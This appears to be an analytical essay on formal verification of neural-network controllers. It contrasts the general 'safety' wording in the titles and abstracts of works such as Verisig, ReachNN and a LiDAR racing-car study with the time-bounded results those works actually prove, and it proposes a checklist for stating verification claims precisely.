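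In their introduction, Ivanov and colleagues write that they verified that the network "will achieve its control task". This is true of 95% of the starting range. Their results table clearly shows the remaining 5%, at one end of the range, and they present the failure there as a benefit of the method, because the designer then knows to start more training runs from that end.

The second demonstration is a quadrotor that follows a flight plan past obstacles. Ivanov and colleagues again state in the introduction that the quadrotor will reach its goal without hitting anything. Their proof shows that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of its plan if it starts in a 10 cm by 10 cm square. They give this initial set in the figure caption and in the results, where they divide the square into 16 parts. Proving all 16 took seven and a half hours of computing in total.

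The abstract of *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduces its method as a way to verify the safety of systems with neural controllers, but the experiments contain no unsafe set. The method replaces the network with a polynomial in each control period, bounds the difference between the two, and then encloses the states that the plant can reach. In each of the six benchmarks, the task is to prove that every run from a small box of starting states is inside a goal region after a certain number of steps.

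A proof that the system reaches the goal does not imply that it stays there. In the first benchmark, x₁ changes at the rate x₂, and the goal is the region where x₁ lies between 0 and 0.2 and x₂ between 0.05 and 0.3. Everywhere in this region x₁ grows by at least 0.05 per second, so every run leaves it within four seconds, whatever the controller does. The equations of three other benchmarks also imply that every run must leave the goal, within 5, 1.7 and 0.5 seconds respectively. A controller could keep the system inside only two of the six goals.

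Huang and colleagues present their results as bounded in time. Their algorithm takes a time horizon as an input, the correctness theorem states that horizon, and the results table gives the number of steps for each proof. For the first benchmark with a ReLU controller, the proof covers 35 steps of 0.2 seconds, or seven seconds. The abstract mentions "safety" as a possible use of such enclosures, so someone who reads only the abstract would not know that the experiments address a different question.

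### A proof for a hallway without reflections

The premise about the model is the hardest to check by calculation, and few verification studies test it on a real machine. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested it on a one-tenth-scale racing car. A neural network steers the car through a hallway with right-angled turns. The network's only input is a LiDAR scan, which uses a laser to measure the distance to the nearest wall in many directions. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but the networks in most of the experiments used 21.

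The verified property is that the car, starting in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway, never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during a seven-second run. That is enough time to reach top speed, take the first turn and get about halfway along the next hallway. The car takes ten readings a second, so the proof covers 70 control periods.

The proof cannot simply be repeated for the track's further turns, because the states at the end of the run are not in the initial set. The car is still gathering speed at the start but is moving at about 2.4 metres per second by the end. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that future work could use the structure of the hallway to avoid verifying long runs.

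They trained twelve controllers with 21 rays, six with each of the learning algorithms DDPG and TD3. To limit the errors of the analysis, they divided the starting range into 0.5 cm pieces. Where this failed, they tried 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm pieces, and gave up if the smallest pieces took longer than ten hours. Seven controllers passed. Verification did not finish for four, and the verification software crashed on one. None of the five that did not pass is known to be unsafe in the model.

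Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car with each controller, ten times with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway unchanged. A reflected ray does not return to the sensor, so the scan shows open space where there is a wall. The table groups their results by verification outcome.

| Controllers | Number | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
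| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified in pieces of 0.5 cm (all TD3) | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Verified only in pieces of 0.2 cm (all DDPG) | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Did not finish (all DDPG) | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Software crashed (TD3) | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With the surfaces covered, the verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the unverified ones in 45 of 50 (90%). Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the LiDAR model is fairly accurate when there are no reflections, and that verification is "strongly correlated with safe performance" in this setting. The results support the first conclusion, but not the second if it means that a verified controller is safer than an unverified one. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the verified controllers' six crashes to LiDAR faults that remained after covering the surfaces.

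In the unchanged hallway, the two DDPG controllers that had passed verification were safe in only 2 of 20 runs, while the four that had not passed were safe in half of theirs. The groups are small, and ten runs per controller give only a rough estimate. But being found safe in a model without reflections clearly did not make those two controllers safe when reflections were present.

The size of the pieces was more informative than whether a controller passed. If a proof succeeds only for small pieces, the enclosures grow quickly, which may mean that the controller reacts strongly to small changes in its input. All five controllers that passed with 0.5 cm pieces did well in both hallways. Ivanov and colleagues also make this connection, reporting that in their simulations, controllers that needed smaller pieces or did not pass took very different paths from nearby starting points.

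The real runs also used a weaker safety criterion than the proofs. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, even if it came within 10 cm of one, which violates the verified property. The table therefore shows how often the cars crashed, and the verified property may have failed more often.

Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the problem in simulation by removing five rays at random near the turn. One of the two weak verified controllers was then safe in 24% of simulated runs, and one of the strong ones in 75%. They tried to train a controller that could handle such faults, but their learning algorithms did not produce one, and they describe the problem as open. Verifying such a controller would also require a more complicated model. Checking the network took about a tenth of the computing time in their proofs. Most of the rest went into the hallway model, because each ray can hit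 one of several walls and each possibility needs a separate analysis.

For a network with 41 rays, verification did not finish within 24 hours on two of the 100 pieces of the starting range, so the proof for that controller leaves out 4 mm of the 20 cm range. The study's abstract fairly puts the limit of current tools at around 40 rays, but the gap appears only in a note under the results table.

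### Titles, abstracts and what was checked

The next table compares the wording of eight works on neural controllers with the scope of their results.

| Work | Wording in title or abstract | Scope of the result | Where the scope appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verisig, by Ivanov and colleagues | "verifying safety properties" | arrival within 112 steps for most starts; a quadrotor near its plan | results tables |
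| ReachNN, by Huang and colleagues | "verify the safety" | arrival in a goal region after a fixed number of steps | theorem and results |
| Racing car, by Ivanov and colleagues | "Verifying the Safety" | seven seconds and one turn | evaluation section |
| Tutorial, by Li and colleagues | "stability and safety" | bounds for one step, or a condition on a box | problem statements and code |
| ACAS Xu, by Bak and Tran | "is Unsafe" | near collisions of the original networks in ideal flight | abstract |
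| Linear plants, by Jouret and colleagues | "Safety verification" | all future time, for a linear plant | abstract |
| Split induction, by Zhou and Tripakis | "safety verification" | all reachable states, in discrete steps | definitions |
| VerSAILLE, by Teuber and colleagues | "Provably Safe" | all future time, in some of the scenarios tested | abstract |

None of these works concludes from a bounded check that a controller is safe for all time. The last three have proofs without a time limit, and their use of "safe" matches what they prove. Teuber and colleagues state in the abstract that their collision avoidance networks passed only in some scenarios. Bak and Tran list the ideal assumptions in their abstract and add in the introduction that the proof of safety needs stricter limits on the drone's speed. They later describe their method more loosely, as the first to provide safety guarantees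 for these networks while varying all the operating conditions, although the guarantees hold only for the rounded system and at restricted speeds.

The titles and abstracts of the first three works in the table use the general word, and the bound comes later. The racing car study is the clearest example, since neither its title nor its abstract shows that the verified run lasts seven seconds. Its abstract does warn about the difference between modelled and real performance. The closing discussion is more modest than the title, stressing how small a part of a LiDAR scan the tools can handle and how hard it is to train a robust controller. Ivanov and colleagues use "verifying the safety" to describe the study's goal and never call the car safe.

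Verisig differs in that Ivanov and colleagues pose the general problem for every time t ≥ 0, but both demonstrations use tasks that end. A reader could easily assume that the tool had solved the general problem.

Two works from 2026 state the bound prominently. Akinwande and colleagues include a fixed number of steps in their definition of a safe system, and the competition report by Sasaki and colleagues gives the time horizon of every benchmark. The tutorial by Li and colleagues, also from 2026, explains that repeating the one-step calculation gives a reachability analysis, which covers as many steps as the user calculates. When a condition applies to a box, they include the box in the problem. The general language in their abstract describes what users want to verify, so it isn't an overstatement.

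Papers tend to omit time bounds when they describe other groups' work. The racing car study describes earlier closed-loop methods as following the plant over time to ensure that all reachable states are safe, without mentioning that they follow it for a limited time. Bak and Tran describe Verisig as a method that verifies systems with neural controllers, also without mentioning a time horizon. They note that earlier closed-loop analyses of the ACAS Xu networks covered only specific scenarios with small sets of starting states, but they are less careful about time.

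The theorem behind dReach has also been reported without its bounds. Gao and colleagues proved it only for a limited number of jumps, flows of limited length and bounded variables. In the racing car study, the result reads "reachability is δ-decidable for Type 2 computable functions", meaning functions that a program can compute to any desired accuracy. The Verisig paper contains almost the same sentence. A reader would think that allowing the tolerance δ is enough to make reachability decidable.

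In the Verisig paper, omitting the bound is harmless because the sentence concerns the network alone. The hybrid system for a network with L layers makes L jumps, and no flow lasts longer than 1, so a search with k = L and M = 1 covers every run. Once the network controls a plant, the loop has no last jump and the missing bound matters. The experiments used Flow\*, which computes enclosures and has no decidability guarantee, because Ivanov and colleagues found that dReach did not scale well enough for their examples.

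Papers that offer an alternative to time-bounded analysis, such as that of Teuber and colleagues, do mention the time limit. Jouret and colleagues are right that existing reachability methods are limited to finite-time safety, but they also write that these methods are limited to discrete-time systems, which is inaccurate because Verisig and ReachNN both analyse plants that move continuously between readings. Authors who need the limitation to motivate their own method have a reason to mention it, and may also exaggerate it.

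Ten works are too few to estimate how common such omissions are in the field. They suggest that the results sections are reliable, but that the general phrases in titles, introductions and descriptions of related work should not be relied on for claims about a machine.

### What speaks for bounded results

Bounded methods are good at finding faults. When one piece of the starting range failed verification, Ivanov and colleagues found a run in which the car on the hill misses its target reward. Bak and Tran found near collisions at far more varied speeds than random simulation did. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, no drone that came too close to an intruder flew faster than 452 feet per second, but their search found a case at 882 feet per second. The usual objections to bounded proofs do not weaken these findings, because an unsafe run can be found without a long horizon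 or a complete initial set. A δ-unsafe verdict or a loose enclosure is not enough to establish a fault, so the search has to end in an unsafe run of the exact model.

A common bound also lets researchers compare tools and controllers. Huang and colleagues ran ReachNN on the same benchmarks as Verisig and Sherlock, an earlier tool for ReLU networks. On the first benchmark with a ReLU controller, ReachNN and Sherlock both proved that the system reaches its target after 35 steps, but ReachNN took 3,184 seconds and Sherlock took 41. With a sigmoid controller, which Sherlock can't handle, ReachNN found a proof, while Verisig's enclosures grew out of control after 22 steps. This comparison of the tools is valid even if nobody would ever use these controllers.

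A bounded proof may be enough for a task that ends, provided every run ends within the bound. The car on the hill is an example, because the task is over when the car reaches the top.

The wording is harder to defend on the grounds that "safe" is a term of art, because its technical meaning does not settle how long a result must hold. The defense is that specialists know the word always refers to a model, an initial set and a list of unsafe states, so papers need not repeat them. This is largely true of the model and the unsafe states, because no verification tool can run without them. But definitions differ on time. Jouret and colleagues define safety in control as staying in a set of safe states for all future time, and Zhou and Tripakis require a safe condition to hold in every reachable state, while Akinwande and colleagues require only a fixed number of steps. A specialist who reads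 "verified safe" therefore cannot tell whether the result covers seven seconds or the life of the machine.

The meaning of "safe" can also change within a single study. In the racing car experiments, the car is "safe" in the proofs if it stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls, and in the real runs if it doesn't crash. Both meanings are reasonable and explained, but a summary that calls both results "safe" loses the difference.

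### An accurate claim, line by line

A short list of entries is enough to prevent these problems. A dReach verdict needs nine, and the table gives them for controller A at k = 46.

| Entry | Controller A at k = 46 |
| --- | --- |
| Controller | u = 0.8 − tanh(x), computed exactly |
| Model | x' = u, with a reading exactly every 0.1 seconds and a constant command in between; no wind, delay or sensor error |
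| Initial set | x between −0.1 and 0.1, just after a reading, with the matching command |
| Unsafe set | x < −1 or x > 1 |
| Domain | x from −2 to 2, u from −0.2 to 1.8, clock s from 0 to 1 |
| k | 46, with a refutation at every depth from 0 to 46 |
| M | 1 second; the mode condition ends each flow after 0.1 seconds |
| δ | 0.00001 |
| Solver | dReach with dReal; "safe" is the only correct answer at this δ |

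The domain extends past both ends of the rail, so no run can leave the domain before it becomes unsafe. A user would also record the program versions and whether a separate checker has confirmed the refutations.

The claim is that, in this model, a cart that starts between −0.1 and 0.1 under controller A stays on the rail for the first 4.7 seconds. It gives the time in seconds because few readers can convert k and M themselves. It omits δ because a safe verdict applies to the exact model and guarantees no margin.

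The closed-loop premise holds because the formula includes both the network and the plant. To apply the claim to a real cart, an engineer has to justify each of the other premises. For example, a brake that locks the wheels after four seconds would justify the horizon, a stop that holds the cart in the middle until launch would justify the initial set, and measurements on a sheltered rail could support the model.

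For the racing car, the same list would show a TD3 network with 21 rays, a hallway model without reflections, a starting range of 20 cm, an unsafe zone within 30 cm of the walls, and a seven-second run with one turn. A reader would know from the model entry to ask about reflections.

For controller B at k = 46, the entries could be the same as for controller A except for the offset of 0.5. The difference between the controllers appears only if the user adds the interval from −0.9 to 0.9 as an inductive invariant, along with the two one-period checks that prove it. The user can then enter "any number of jumps" for k, which would be false for controller A.
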